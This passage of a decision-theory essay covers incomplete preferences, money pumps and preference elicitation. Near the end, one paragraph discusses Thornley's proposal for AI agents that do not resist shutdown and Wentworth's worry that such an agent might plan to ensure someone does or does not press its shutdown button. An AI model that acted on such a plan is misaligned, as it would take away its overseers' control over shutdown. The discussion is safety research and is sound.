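| Philosophy-first completion | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The completions now disagree, so an agent with only the conjecture set may take either box. A Bayesian who weights the completions equally must take the left box, and one who gives the law-first completion a weight of 0.6 must take the right box.

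Bales and colleagues think the variant reveals a flaw in prospectism. In the one-box case the agent should take the dollar whatever the probabilities are, but in the two-box case prospectism requires this only if they are perfectly balanced. The balance must be perfect when the set contains every completion, because on some of them the choice of career matters a million times as much as the raise. If the set contains only the two completions in the table, the left box is better on both whenever the probability that it contains A is between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent who knows roughly how much the raise could matter therefore doesn't need perfectly balanced probabilities. Outside that range, it seems right that the answer should depend on which career is better, because each box is then clearly more likely to lead to one career than the other.

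Choosing the left box in the original case also doesn't commit an agent to using completions. Someone who denies that law and philosophy have any ranking can accept stochastic dominance on its own and take the money. To find out whether she must also use completions, we need a case where every completion favors the same option but neither option stochastically dominates the other.

### Apples, oranges and the independence axiom

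Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives an example. A consumer likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. He would not prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges, written (4, −2), to keeping what he has, written (0, 0). Nor would he prefer losing two apples and gaining four oranges, written (−2, 4), to keeping what he has. Should he accept a gamble that gives him an even chance of each trade?

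On average the lottery gives him an extra apple and an extra orange. If an apple is worth a and an orange b, the lottery's expected utility is a + b, which is positive on every completion of this form, so under the unanimity rule he prefers the lottery. But he will get only one of the two results, and he prefers neither to what he has. His preference for the lottery therefore violates Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*, under which one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. An agent who prefers a coin toss between law and philosophy to a job teaching legal ethics, but prefers neither career to that job, also violates the principle.

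Negative Dominance is weaker than the principles that permit taking the right box, because it compares outcomes across different states. In Hare's case, the left box might yield A+ in one state and the right box A in another. Since A+ is better than A, someone who accepts Negative Dominance can still prefer the left box and take the dollar.

It does conflict with *independence*, the condition in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok that mixing two gambles with a third never changes how they compare. Lederman's proof assumes only that the consumer prefers more fruit to less and is risk-neutral about gambles involving one kind of fruit. With steps of two, the proof runs as follows.

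1. An even chance of gaining or losing two apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of gaining or losing two oranges.
2. By independence, so is a lottery that gives a quarter chance each of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2).
3. Improve (−2, 0) to (−2, 2) and (0, −2) to (2, −2). The lottery is now better than (0, 0).
4. Pair the outcomes differently. An even chance of (0, 2) or (−2, 2) varies only the apples and is as good as (−1, 2). An even chance of (2, 0) or (2, −2) is as good as (2, −1).
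5. By independence, an even chance of (−1, 2) or (2, −1) is better than (0, 0).

If the consumer ranks neither (−1, 2) nor (2, −1) against (0, 0), this violates Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if the consumer is cautious about risk or is willing to make some trades of one fruit for the other.

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. In his theory, a lottery is as good as its average bundle when all its possible outcomes are ranked against one another. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) is as good as (1, 1), but an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) need not be, although its average is the same. He proves that the theory is consistent with stochastic dominance. He admits that it violates independence in a new way, which the usual appeals to caution don't explain, and he leaves open whether a single idea could justify the whole theory.

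Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance gives too much importance to overall rankings. Suppose one job offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, while another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the certain package against either possible outcome of the gamble. But the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values money and holiday at constant rates, she has good reason to prefer the certain package.

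A similar conflict arises in cases involving more than one person. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, a coin flip decides which of two people gets life *a* and which gets life *b*, where the two lives are incomparable. A second lottery gives both people a slightly improved *a* on heads and both *b* on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery, but none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, because every comparison is between a mixed pair of lives and a matching pair. Tarsney and colleagues use this to argue that lives and outcomes must have a complete ranking, a conclusion that Lederman also considers in *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024). They say that someone who wants to keep incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance, especially if she regards incompleteness as indeterminacy between complete rankings.

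The apples example shows why that fits Broome's view. On every sharpening, at least one of (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is better than (0, 0), because their utilities sum to 2a + 2b, which is positive. So it is true that some outcome of the lottery is better, though not true of either one in particular. For Raz and Chang, neither outcome is better, so a preference for the lottery needs some other support, such as the considerations of money and holiday in the job example. Whether completions should guide choice beyond stochastic dominance therefore depends partly on what it means for a pair to be unranked.

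### Letting every completion vote

Unlike Raz, Kaivanto treats the choice as an inference about unknown preferences. Prospectism often permits several options, because each is best on some completion. Kaivanto's *ensemble prospectism* applies a voting rule across all the completions and permits only the winning option. The agent must fix one voting rule in advance and can't break ties at random, so that the rule blocks the losing series of trades that Martin Peterson devised against prospectism.

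Where the agent knows only that A+ is better than A, the Borda rule gives these scores on the three completions without ties:

| Completion | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The agent should choose A+. Kaivanto rejects weights, but counting the completions weights them equally, since dividing these totals by three gives the averages that she would get from a weight of 1/3 on each completion. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, in the order of the table, B would win by 1.6 to 1.3.

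Kaivanto also claims that the method gives better than even odds of picking the option with the higher utility. He bases this on a puzzle about two slips of paper, each with a number on it. A coin flip decides which slip the player sees, and she has to guess whether its number is the larger. Thomas Cover's solution is to draw a random threshold and say "larger" if the number she sees is above it. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, she is certain to be right, and otherwise she is right half the time. Kaivanto uses the unknown utility of A as the threshold. If B is worse than A, A+ is certainly better than B. If B is better than A, he gives A+ an even chance of being better than B.

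In the puzzle, the even chance comes from the coin that selected the slip. But no coin toss determined whether the agent prefers A+ to B, so here the even chance is an assumption about her preferences, the kind of probability the method was supposed to avoid. Someone who denies that A+ and B are ranked would also deny that there is a higher utility to pick.

When each completion gets an equal vote, the result depends on which options the agent lists. If she lists only A and B, they tie. If she adds A+, B beats A by three points to one, although the possibility of a raise in law is no reason to prefer philosophy to law without the raise. Adding B+ instead reverses the result, and adding both restores the tie. Dividing the raise into smaller steps also changes the result, even though the agent learns nothing new about law or philosophy. With a single raise of $1,000, law with the raise ranks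 above philosophy in two out of three completions. With ten raises of $100, and every intermediate salary listed, law at the same top salary ranks above philosophy in 11 out of 12.

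## Whether unranked options lead to losses in a series of choices

When a rule permits several options, an agent can follow it at every step in a series of choices and still end up with a loss. Such a rule seems harmless when the agent chooses only once.

Suppose the undecided person holds an offer of the better-paid law job, A+. A recruiter lets her swap it for the philosophy job, B, and then swap B for the law job without the raise, A. She ranks neither A+ against B nor B against A, so maximality permits both swaps. E-admissibility permits them too, because B beats A+ on a philosophy-first completion and A beats B on a law-first one. If she makes both swaps, she ends up in law without the extra $1,000. Philosophers call such a series a *money pump* because the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with something worse than it had at the start. Ruth Chang described a pump of this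 form in 1997. In economics, *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites work by Michael Mandler and others on consumers with transitive but incomplete preferences, who may choose in circles when they have to choose.

The loss can be much larger than $1,000. With the utilities used earlier, the preferred career on either completion is worth $10,000 more to her than the other. While she acts on the philosophy-first completion, she will give up almost $10,000 of salary to move into philosophy. If she then acts on the law-first completion, she will give up almost $10,000 more to move back, leaving her in law again with nearly $20,000 less.

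### Changing completions between choices

Each swap makes sense on some completion, but no completion supports both. The first swap requires B above A+ and the second requires A above B, which together would put A above A+ and contradict the known order. She can therefore lose the raise only if she acts on different completions at different steps. If she draws one of the six tie-free completions at random before each choice, she makes the first swap with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/2, so she loses the raise with probability 1/12. If she draws only from A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B and B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A, that probability rises to 1/4.

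Suppose an agent picks one completion at the start and acts on it throughout. Each option she swaps to ranks at least as high on that completion as the one she gives up, so her last option ranks at least as high as her first. Any option worse than her first in the known order ranks lower on every completion, so she can't end up with it. This holds whichever completion she picks, and she need not believe that it is her true ranking. If the options are gambles, she must also keep to one utility function for that completion.

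Even with a fixed completion, she can miss a gain if she looks only one step ahead. Suppose she holds A, and the recruiter will offer B for A and then A+ for B. On the law-first completion, she refuses B and never gets the raise. If she knows about the second offer in advance, she accepts both. To stay consistent, she must also act on preferences she doesn't have. On the philosophy-first completion, she must choose B over A+ every time, although she has no preference between them.

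### Permitted losses and forced losses

An agent with the cyclic preferences x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x is in a worse position than the undecided person. If it holds x, it will pay a little to swap x for z, then z for y, then y for x, and its preferences require each swap. The undecided person could have kept A+ at the first step or B at the second without acting against any preference. Elliott Thornley (2023) therefore calls the undecided person's pump "non-forcing" in *There are no coherence theorems*.

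Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, names the two kinds of protection. An agent is *unexploitable* if no money pump can force it into a loss. It is *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An agent with a known order is unexploitable because, if it strictly preferred what it received in every swap, transitivity would put the last option above the first. Petersen proves a version that also covers ties, requires no foresight, and replaces transitivity with a weaker condition, *Suzumura consistency*, under which no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

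Martin Peterson sets a stricter standard than unexploitability. In his "weak money pump" argument against Hare's prospectism, he claims that we should reject any theory that even permits a series of choices the agent knows in advance will end in a sure loss. Prospectism permits such a series when the agent applies it to each choice separately, whereas Kaivanto's voting rule, fixed in advance, does not. Peterson has a good case against prospectism used in that way. But the fault lies in how the agent gets from preferences to choices, and an agent with the same gaps in its preferences could use a rule that takes the whole series into account.

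### Gustafsson's forcing argument

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to show that the gaps themselves are at fault. In Thornley's account, the argument starts from the simple pump and runs as follows:

1. Once the agent holds B, swapping it for A can't be irrational, because it does not prefer B to A. The fact that it once held A+ is irrelevant, because the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this principle *Decision-Tree Separability*.
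2. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent could have kept A+.
3. An irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice. The second swap is not irrational, so the first one must be.

It follows that an agent must keep A+ whenever the alternative leads to a choice between A and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build another money pump, in which an agent that follows both the requirement and its own preferences can't avoid the loss.

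The requirement is hard to accept. An agent that swaps A+ for B can keep B, which is no worse than A+. The requirement makes the agent avoid a situation because it might choose badly there, even though it could choose well without losing anything. Separability creates this problem by making the agent disregard the fact that it gave up A+, which is the only fact that counts against taking A. Gustafsson defends the principle by arguing that a preference between two options should not depend on the past. But an agent that keeps B because it gave up A+ has not changed its preferences. It had no preference between A and B before the first swap and has none afterwards, and it uses the past only to choose between them.

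This argument matters because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, as Thornley points out. They therefore don't apply directly to Lederman's consumer, whose preferences are incomplete and violate independence. Completeness isn't enough to prevent losses either. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that agents who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds can lose, for no gain, something they could have kept. Ranking acts by their lowest expected utility, as Gilboa and colleagues do in their second relation, can produce complete preferences that include this preference for known odds.

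### Keeping the present option

Truman Bewley added an assumption of *inertia* to his unanimity model, under which the agent keeps its present option unless every candidate ranks the new one higher. Inertia stops the career pump at the first swap, because the law-first completion ranks A+ above B. It also stops every other such pump, since the agent accepts only swaps that are improvements according to every candidate.

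However, inertia makes the agent miss gains. If it holds A and could swap A for B and then B for A+, it refuses B and keeps A. Comparing whole plans instead of single swaps helps only if the second offer is nearly certain. Suppose the agent, once it holds B, is offered A+ with probability q. On the law-first completion, the plan of accepting both offers is worth 11q and keeping A is worth 10, so the plan is better than keeping A on every candidate only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%. Even then, the agent must suspend inertia to make the second swap, because the philosophy-first completion ranks B above A+.

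Inertia also makes the outcome depend on the starting point. Two people with the same preferences and the same offers will stay in different careers for life if one starts in law and the other in philosophy. And if the recruiter offers A+ and B together before the person holds either, she has no current option to keep, so she needs another rule.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

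Thornley proposes a less restrictive rule, under which an agent should never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it has turned down. The undecided person may swap A+ for B, but she may not then take A. Giving up her starting option counts as turning it down, so she can never end up with anything worse than that option.

This rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gave up A+ and must now choose between A and some option C. The rule bars A, so the agent must choose C, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred A to C. But then A and C would both be worse than A+, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A+.

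Thornley's rule requires much less than commitment to a completion. If her first swap, of A+ for B, committed her to a completion, it would settle every comparison among the four options, because only one of the six tie-free completions, B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A, puts B above A+. The rule only bars A, and she may even swap B back for A+.

The rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down, and what it may choose depends on its past choices as well as the current options. For example, someone who started with B may take A, but someone who gave up A+ for B may not. The rule also fails when something unexpected happens. If the philosophy job falls through and only A and unemployment remain, the rule bars both, though she obviously ought to take A. Thornley would attribute a loss in such a case to ignorance rather than to her preferences, which is fair, but the rule still needs an exception for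 it.

### Planning the whole series

Petersen's formal statement extends the protection to missed gains and uncertain events. It builds on *Strong Maximality*, a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, the agent eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, and then every option that is equally good as an eliminated one. Petersen's version, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, applies the rule to plans and adds a way of choosing among those that survive. At each step, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable from where it stands and sets aside any that were strictly worse than a plan available at an earlier step.

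At the start of the career pump, the agent has three plans, which end with A+, B and A. The plan that ends with A is worse than the one that ends with A+, so the agent may follow either of the other two. After it swaps A+ for B, it could either keep B or take A if it considered only its remaining options. It keeps B because the plan that ends with A was worse than another plan available at the start. If the agent instead starts with A and knows it will be offered B and then A+, it rules out keeping A because that is worse than making both swaps.

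Theorists disagree about how an agent should follow a plan over time, so Petersen considers three approaches:

- A *naive* agent chooses the plan that now looks best and reconsiders at every step. It avoids sure losses when it knows the outcomes in advance. It also avoids them under uncertainty, if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. Strong Maximality alone does not always protect it, but the dynamic version does, even when the probability of an event depends on its later plans.
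- A *resolute* agent adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it, so it never carries out one that was worse than another from the start.

Gaps in an agent's preferences do not by themselves make losses inevitable. To avoid losses, the agent needs to keep a record of its past options and foresee its possible future ones, and it is protected only as far ahead as it can foresee them.

### The dispute about coherence theorems

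Some writers on AI have argued that any sufficiently advanced artificial agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because an agent that doesn't will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. They often cite "coherence theorems" as proof. Thornley replies that no theorem shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify which preferences expected utility can represent, and do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. In an early version of the argument, from 2007, Steve Omohundro leaves out completeness and treats any transitive relation as if it ranked every option.

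A commenter on Thornley's post objects that this definition of "coherence theorem" is too narrow, and that few writers held the strong view the post attacks. The commenter argues that an agent could break the axioms in one trivial situation that never arises, and expected utility would still describe it well enough. Thornley replies that he is attacking the weaker claim that every agent which does not maximise expected utility will suffer an avoidable loss in at least *one* possible situation. Petersen's agent is a counterexample to that claim if its preferences count as incomplete, and the rest of the dispute is about whether they remain incomplete.

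### A committee that can make agreements

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and the other prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. Each member corresponds to a completion of the agent's preferences, and the veto corresponds to Bewley's inertia. Wentworth's favourite example is a financial market, where traders accept an exchange only if none of them loses by it. The market as a whole has no utility function, because which trades it allows depends on how past trades have distributed wealth.

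Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reject that picture. They argue that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that such agreements complete the committee's preferences. Their example, also about pizzas, has the same structure as A, B and A+. Both members prefer A+ to A. The law-first member vetoes a swap from A to B, and the philosophy-first member vetoes a swap from B to A+.

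Suppose the committee will face one of two situations. With probability 0.3 it will hold A and may swap it for B. With probability 0.7 it will hold B and may swap it for A+. As before, the law-first completion assigns utilities of 11, 10 and 0 to A+, A and B, and the philosophy-first completion assigns them 1, 0 and 10.

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ | Law-first member expects | Philosophy-first member expects |
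|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Randomised agreement | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

If both members simply give up their vetoes, the philosophy-first member loses, because the swap away from philosophy comes up more often than the swap towards it. Under the randomised agreement, the law-first member gives up its veto for certain and the philosophy-first member does so with probability 3/7. The committee then moves from B to A+ with probability 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, as often as it moves from A to B. The chance of B stays at 0.7, and the 0.3 chance of A becomes a 0.3 chance of A+. Both members gain, and neither has to compare its utilities with the other's.

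The random draw also removes the gap that blocked the trades. With probability 3/7, the committee now ranks A+ above B and B above A. Otherwise, it ranks both A+ and B above A but doesn't rank them against each other. A utility function can represent this second case by giving A+ and B the same number.

The 3/7 is the ratio of 0.3 to 0.7, so it depends only on the offers. Someone 95% sure that she ranks law first and someone 95% sure that she ranks philosophy first would use the same figure. It is part of a policy for making trades, not a belief about which completion is true. The agreement therefore doesn't support the Bayesian view that completions should carry weights.

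The agreement does require a precise probability for the offers. If the true probability of holding A is below about 0.28, the philosophy-first member loses from the agreement, and if it is above about 0.32, the law-first member does. If the members know only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.4, no choice of randomising probabilities benefits both across the whole range. The less the raise matters compared with the choice of career, the narrower the range in which both members gain. Over many offers, the members could avoid estimating the probability by keeping a tally and allowing one swap from B to A+ for each earlier swap from A to B. Each pair of swaps leaves both members one unit better off, but if the offers stop before a pair is complete, the law-first member has given something up for nothing.

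Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the members must agree about which offers to expect, and that the members plan ahead when they make the agreement but look only at the current trade afterwards. Thornley's objection, in a comment on the post, centres on the second point. He suggests a *Caprice Rule*, under which an agent never follows a series of trades if another available series ends with something at least as good on every candidate and better on at least one. An agent that follows this rule and knows it can trade A for B and then B for A+ will not stay with A, so it needs no agreement. An agent that does not look ahead will not notice that it missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth replies that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come, as with most real trades.

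### Whether a plan completes the preferences

Uncertain offers do not defeat a planner that has probabilities for them, but they do show how close planning can come to completing its preferences. In the numerical example, the agent can refuse both swaps, accept both, accept only B or accept only A+. No other single policy beats refusing both on both completions, but the randomised agreement does. A planner that can randomise will therefore not refuse both. Each of the remaining three policies fits a complete ranking of the three options:

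| Policy | Ranking that it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept only B | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| Accept only A+ | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |
| Accept both | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |

The example is typical. With finitely many candidates and policies, if no other policy, even a random one, unanimously beats a given policy, then that policy has the highest weighted sum of the candidates' expected utilities for some positive weights. As in Bade's theorem, these weights need not represent anyone's beliefs. So an agent that avoids every such loss in a series of choices it foresees will act like *some* maximiser of expected utility within that series.

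In a discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argues that if the agent picks one acceptable plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, it has completed them at the start. Petersen replies that choosing an option does not show that the agent had to choose it. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one and walks towards it. Anyone who sees its direction can predict where it will end up, but it could have picked the other, and might do so next time. The two are partly talking about different things, because Wentworth is right about what the agent will do once it has a plan, and Petersen is right that the plan does not reveal a preference that would settle a new and separate choice.

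Petersen has more difficulty with offers that the agent never considered. If the agent gives up A+ for B without imagining that anyone might offer A, it must then refuse A, although it does not rank A against B. Petersen calls this shrinking of the permissible options *trammelling*, and proves that it is limited. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, however many unforeseen offers arrive.

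The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, but for careers and salaries it usually isn't. The undecided person can compare both A and B with a law job that pays ten million dollars a year, but she can't compare A with B. Petersen's limit therefore applies only when no improvement could make the options comparable, which excludes ordinary cases where a large enough raise would.

Thornley's proposal for AI systems that do not resist shutdown relies on gaps of the first kind. The agent ranks possible lifetimes of the same length, but has no preference between two of different lengths, however good either one is. Wentworth worries that such an agent would settle on a plan that ensures someone presses the shutdown button, or on one that ensures nobody does, and Petersen agrees that the gaps alone don't prevent this. In the latest version, from 2025, the gaps and some further conditions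 imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown. To protect the gaps from money pumps, Thornley relies on agents that make a plan and keep to it. He argues that it doesn't matter whether philosophers consider this irrational, as long as designers can train agents to do it. To create the gaps, designers would lower an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lifetimes of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and his coauthors have tested this training successfully on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

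## How the two models learn from new comparisons

An agent with incomplete preferences can try to fill some of the gaps before it chooses. Suppose the undecided person works in a law office for a summer and teaches philosophy in the autumn. She concludes that she prefers law to philosophy at the basic salaries, so A ≻ B.

### One answer in both models

Three of the six tie-free completions put B above A, so the new comparison contradicts them. If she has a conjecture set, she discards all three. A Bayesian sets their weights to zero and rescales the others so they add up to 1. If every completion started with a weight of 1/6, each of the remaining three now has 1/3.

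| Comparison | Probability before | Probability after | Set before | Set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over B | 5/6 | 1 | possible | certain |
| A+ over B+ | 1/2 | 2/3 | possible | possible |
| A over B+ | 1/6 | 1/3 | possible | possible |

In both models, A+ ≻ B now follows by transitivity, but only the Bayesian has learned anything about the other two comparisons. Given a choice between A+ and B+, she takes A+, and her probability of picking the better job has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. In the set model, either job could still be better, so maximality still permits both.

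The rise to 2/3 depends on the equal weights, so it is only as trustworthy as they are. With a set, she can also learn about one pair from another without using weights, but only if an assumption links the pairs. If equal raises cannot change which career is better, she starts with only four completions. Learning that A ≻ B leaves the two that rank A+ above B+, so she knows that A+ is the better job.

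### Mistakes, new candidates and refuted lists

People sometimes misreport or misjudge their preferences. Suppose a person answers correctly 90% of the time. When she reports A ≻ B, the weight of each completion that agrees rises from 1/6 to 0.3, and the weight of each of the others falls from 1/6 to 1/30. If she later gives the opposite answer, all the weights return to 1/6.

Elimination, by contrast, either keeps a completion or discards it. If she discards three completions because of a mistaken answer, she may discard the right one, and later answers will not bring it back. To reduce this risk, she can discard a completion only when her answers would be very improbable if it were correct. With a 10% error rate, the probability that answers contradict a correct completion is 0.1 for one out of one and 0.01 for two out of two, so a test at the 5% level discards a completion after two contrary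 answers but not after one. Someone who rejects weights can accept this test, because it assigns probabilities only to the answers, not to the completions. The test still requires an error rate and a cutoff, and it assumes that she does not repeat the same mistake.

A constant error rate is also unrealistic, since people make more mistakes when two options are close. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a standard model in which a person adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the utility of each option before comparing them. She picks the better of two options with probability Φ(d/(√2σ)), where d is the difference in utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. She is right about 76% of the time if d equals σ and about 98% of the time if d equals 3σ. A Bayesian who accepts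 this model can use the frequency of mistakes to learn how large the differences in utility are, which is impossible with error-free comparisons between sure things.

A candidate that the agent had not thought of is harder to add to a distribution than to a set. Suppose that her only conjectures were A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B and B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A, and that she now thinks of B+ ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ B. She can add it to the set once she has checked it against the known order, including any answers already received. In a distribution that gave the two old candidates weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the new candidate's weight must come from theirs. Bayes' rule does not determine how much, because it only redistributes weight among candidates that already have some. She could keep the old ratio of three to two and choose weights of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, but nothing she has learned supports giving the new candidate 0.25 rather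 than 0.1.

Sometimes the answers eliminate every candidate. Suppose she still has only the two original conjectures, because she assumed that $1,000 could never affect her choice of career. She then finds that she prefers A+ to B and B+ to A. The first preference rules out the philosophy-first conjecture, and the second rules out the law-first one. The answers are still consistent, because four of the six tie-free completions contain both preferences, so her assumption was wrong. If the answers had instead formed a cycle with the known order, no completion would have fitted them, and she would have had to withdraw an answer or an older preference.

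A Bayesian with the same two candidates and no allowance for mistakes would be equally stuck, because she would have to divide by zero to apply Bayes' rule. If she allows for mistakes, she can always update. At a 10% error rate, A+ ≻ B multiplies the odds on the law-first candidate by nine and B+ ≻ A divides them by nine, so the two answers together leave her weights unchanged. This would still be true if she asked both questions ten times and got the same answers every time. Each such pair of answers has a probability of only 0.09 under either candidate, compared with 0.81 under the completions she left out. A careful Bayesian will calculate this and reject her list. But that calculation tests the whole list, much like the criticism that Miller recommends, and updating the weights would never have prompted her to do it.

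### What a question is worth

In the earlier example, the three careers x, y and z are worth 10, 0 and 4 on u₁ and 0, 10 and 4 on u₂. If the agent must choose now, it picks z under minimax regret, which may be worth 6 less than the best career. If the agent can first ask a question whose answer reveals which utility function is right, it can then pick the best career, and the largest regret falls to zero.

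Suppose a Bayesian gives u₁ a weight of 0.95. If she doesn't ask the question, she takes x, which has an expected utility of 9.5. If she asks, she always gets 10, so the answer is worth 0.5 to her. If asking costs one unit, say in lost wages, she shouldn't ask, but an agent that compares the cost with the fall in regret should. At equal weights the answer is worth 5, so she should ask too. In general, the answer is worth ten times the smaller weight.

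The Bayesian approach seems better whenever evidence supports the weights, because an agent that uses only the set will value an answer it could almost have predicted as highly as one it could not. However, both calculations rely on a common scale. Tripling u₂ increases the fall in regret from 6 to 10 and the Bayesian gain from 0.5 to 1.5, which is enough to make the Bayesian agent ask after all.

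*UCP-Networks* (2013) describes a program that chooses questions by their effect on minimax regret, and notes a related weakness. The program rates each question by its least helpful answer, so it treats a question as worthless if one answer would change nothing, even when the other answer would settle the decision and is very likely. The paper suggests using probability distributions over utility functions to guide the choice of questions instead.

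The same difference appears when the agent wants to learn its full ranking in as few questions as possible. With six completions, no plan can guarantee to finish in fewer than three questions, and a plan that starts by comparing A with B never needs more than three. Now suppose that A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B has a weight of 0.9 and the other five completions have 0.02 each. A Bayesian should start by comparing A with B+, because A ranks above B+ only in the first completion, so there is a 90% chance that she can stop after one question. Her plan takes 1.24 questions on average and at most four, while the cautious plan of starting with A and B takes 2.08 on average and at most three.

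Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, studies how to limit both the maximum and the average number of questions for a method that sorts options into two categories. The user's answers must show which groups of criteria are enough to put an option in the better category. Hansel's algorithm guarantees that the number of questions stays within a fixed limit. To find the plan with the lowest average number of questions, Ersek Uyanık had to search trees of possible questions, and did so for up to four criteria.

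### Questioning until the regret is small

Programs that advise a user can apply minimax regret one question at a time. Such a program starts with a set U of candidate utility functions and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the option whose largest regret is smallest.
2. If that regret is below a chosen tolerance, it recommends the option and stops.
3. Otherwise it asks a question and removes every utility function that contradicts the answer.

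*RIGA* (2023), which combines this procedure with a genetic search algorithm, calls the recommended option "necessarily optimal" when its regret is zero. The option is then best under every remaining utility function, so further questions could not improve the choice. Removing utility functions can never increase an option's largest regret, so new answers never weaken the program's guarantee about its recommendation, as long as the answers are correct and U contained the right function to begin with.

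The procedure doesn't specify which question to ask. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) compares several strategies for choosing questions in problems such as configuring a product with many features. The answers narrow the upper and lower limits on a utility. For example, the program might ask whether the user prefers a particular outcome for sure or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

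Suppose z is known to be worth 4, x and y between 0 and 10 each, and a fourth job, t, between −20 and 3. A program would recommend z, with a regret of up to 6. Under the strategy that Boutilier and colleagues call *halve largest gap*, the program asks about the widest range, so it starts with t and needs two questions to make that range narrower than the others. Neither question helps, because t can't be as good as z. Under their *current solution* strategy, the program asks only about the job it currently recommends and the rival that could beat it by the most, so it first asks whether x is worth more than 5. If x is worth less and the next answer shows that y is worth more, y is certainly the best job and the program stops after two questions.

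Halving the largest gap has the best theoretical guarantee because it reduces uncertainty evenly, but the current solution strategy did much better in the experiments. A third strategy, *optimistic-pessimistic*, did almost as well with far less computation but lacks the same guarantees on the quality of the decision. An earlier paper from the same project, *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, also found that heuristic strategies reached optimal or nearly optimal products with far fewer questions than the strategy with a provable guarantee.

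### Bayesian elicitation

A Bayesian program starts with a distribution over utility functions. For each question it could ask, it calculates how every answer would change the distribution and how good the best option would then be. It averages these results, weighted by the probability of each answer, and asks the question with the largest expected gain. It stops when no expected gain is large enough to justify asking another question. Exact calculation is rarely practical, and a program that looks only one question ahead can miss two questions that are useful only together.

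Some programs choose the question that gives the most information about the utility function, whether or not the answer affects the choice. With equal weights on the six completions, comparing A with B splits them three against three and yields one bit of information. Comparing A with B+ splits them one against five and yields 0.65 bits. Comparing A+ with B+ also yields one bit but, unlike comparing A with B, it determines which of the four jobs is best. A program that measures only information rates these two one-bit questions equally, even though the second is more useful.

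Benavoli and colleagues show how a program can learn a whole utility function this way. They use a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar utilities. In one example, a hidden curve determines a person's preferences, and the program sees only error-free comparisons between points on it. After 30 comparisons, the program's average curve differed somewhat in shape from the hidden one but gave the same preferences. Such comparisons show only which option the person prefers, so the program could not learn the curve's exact shape from them.

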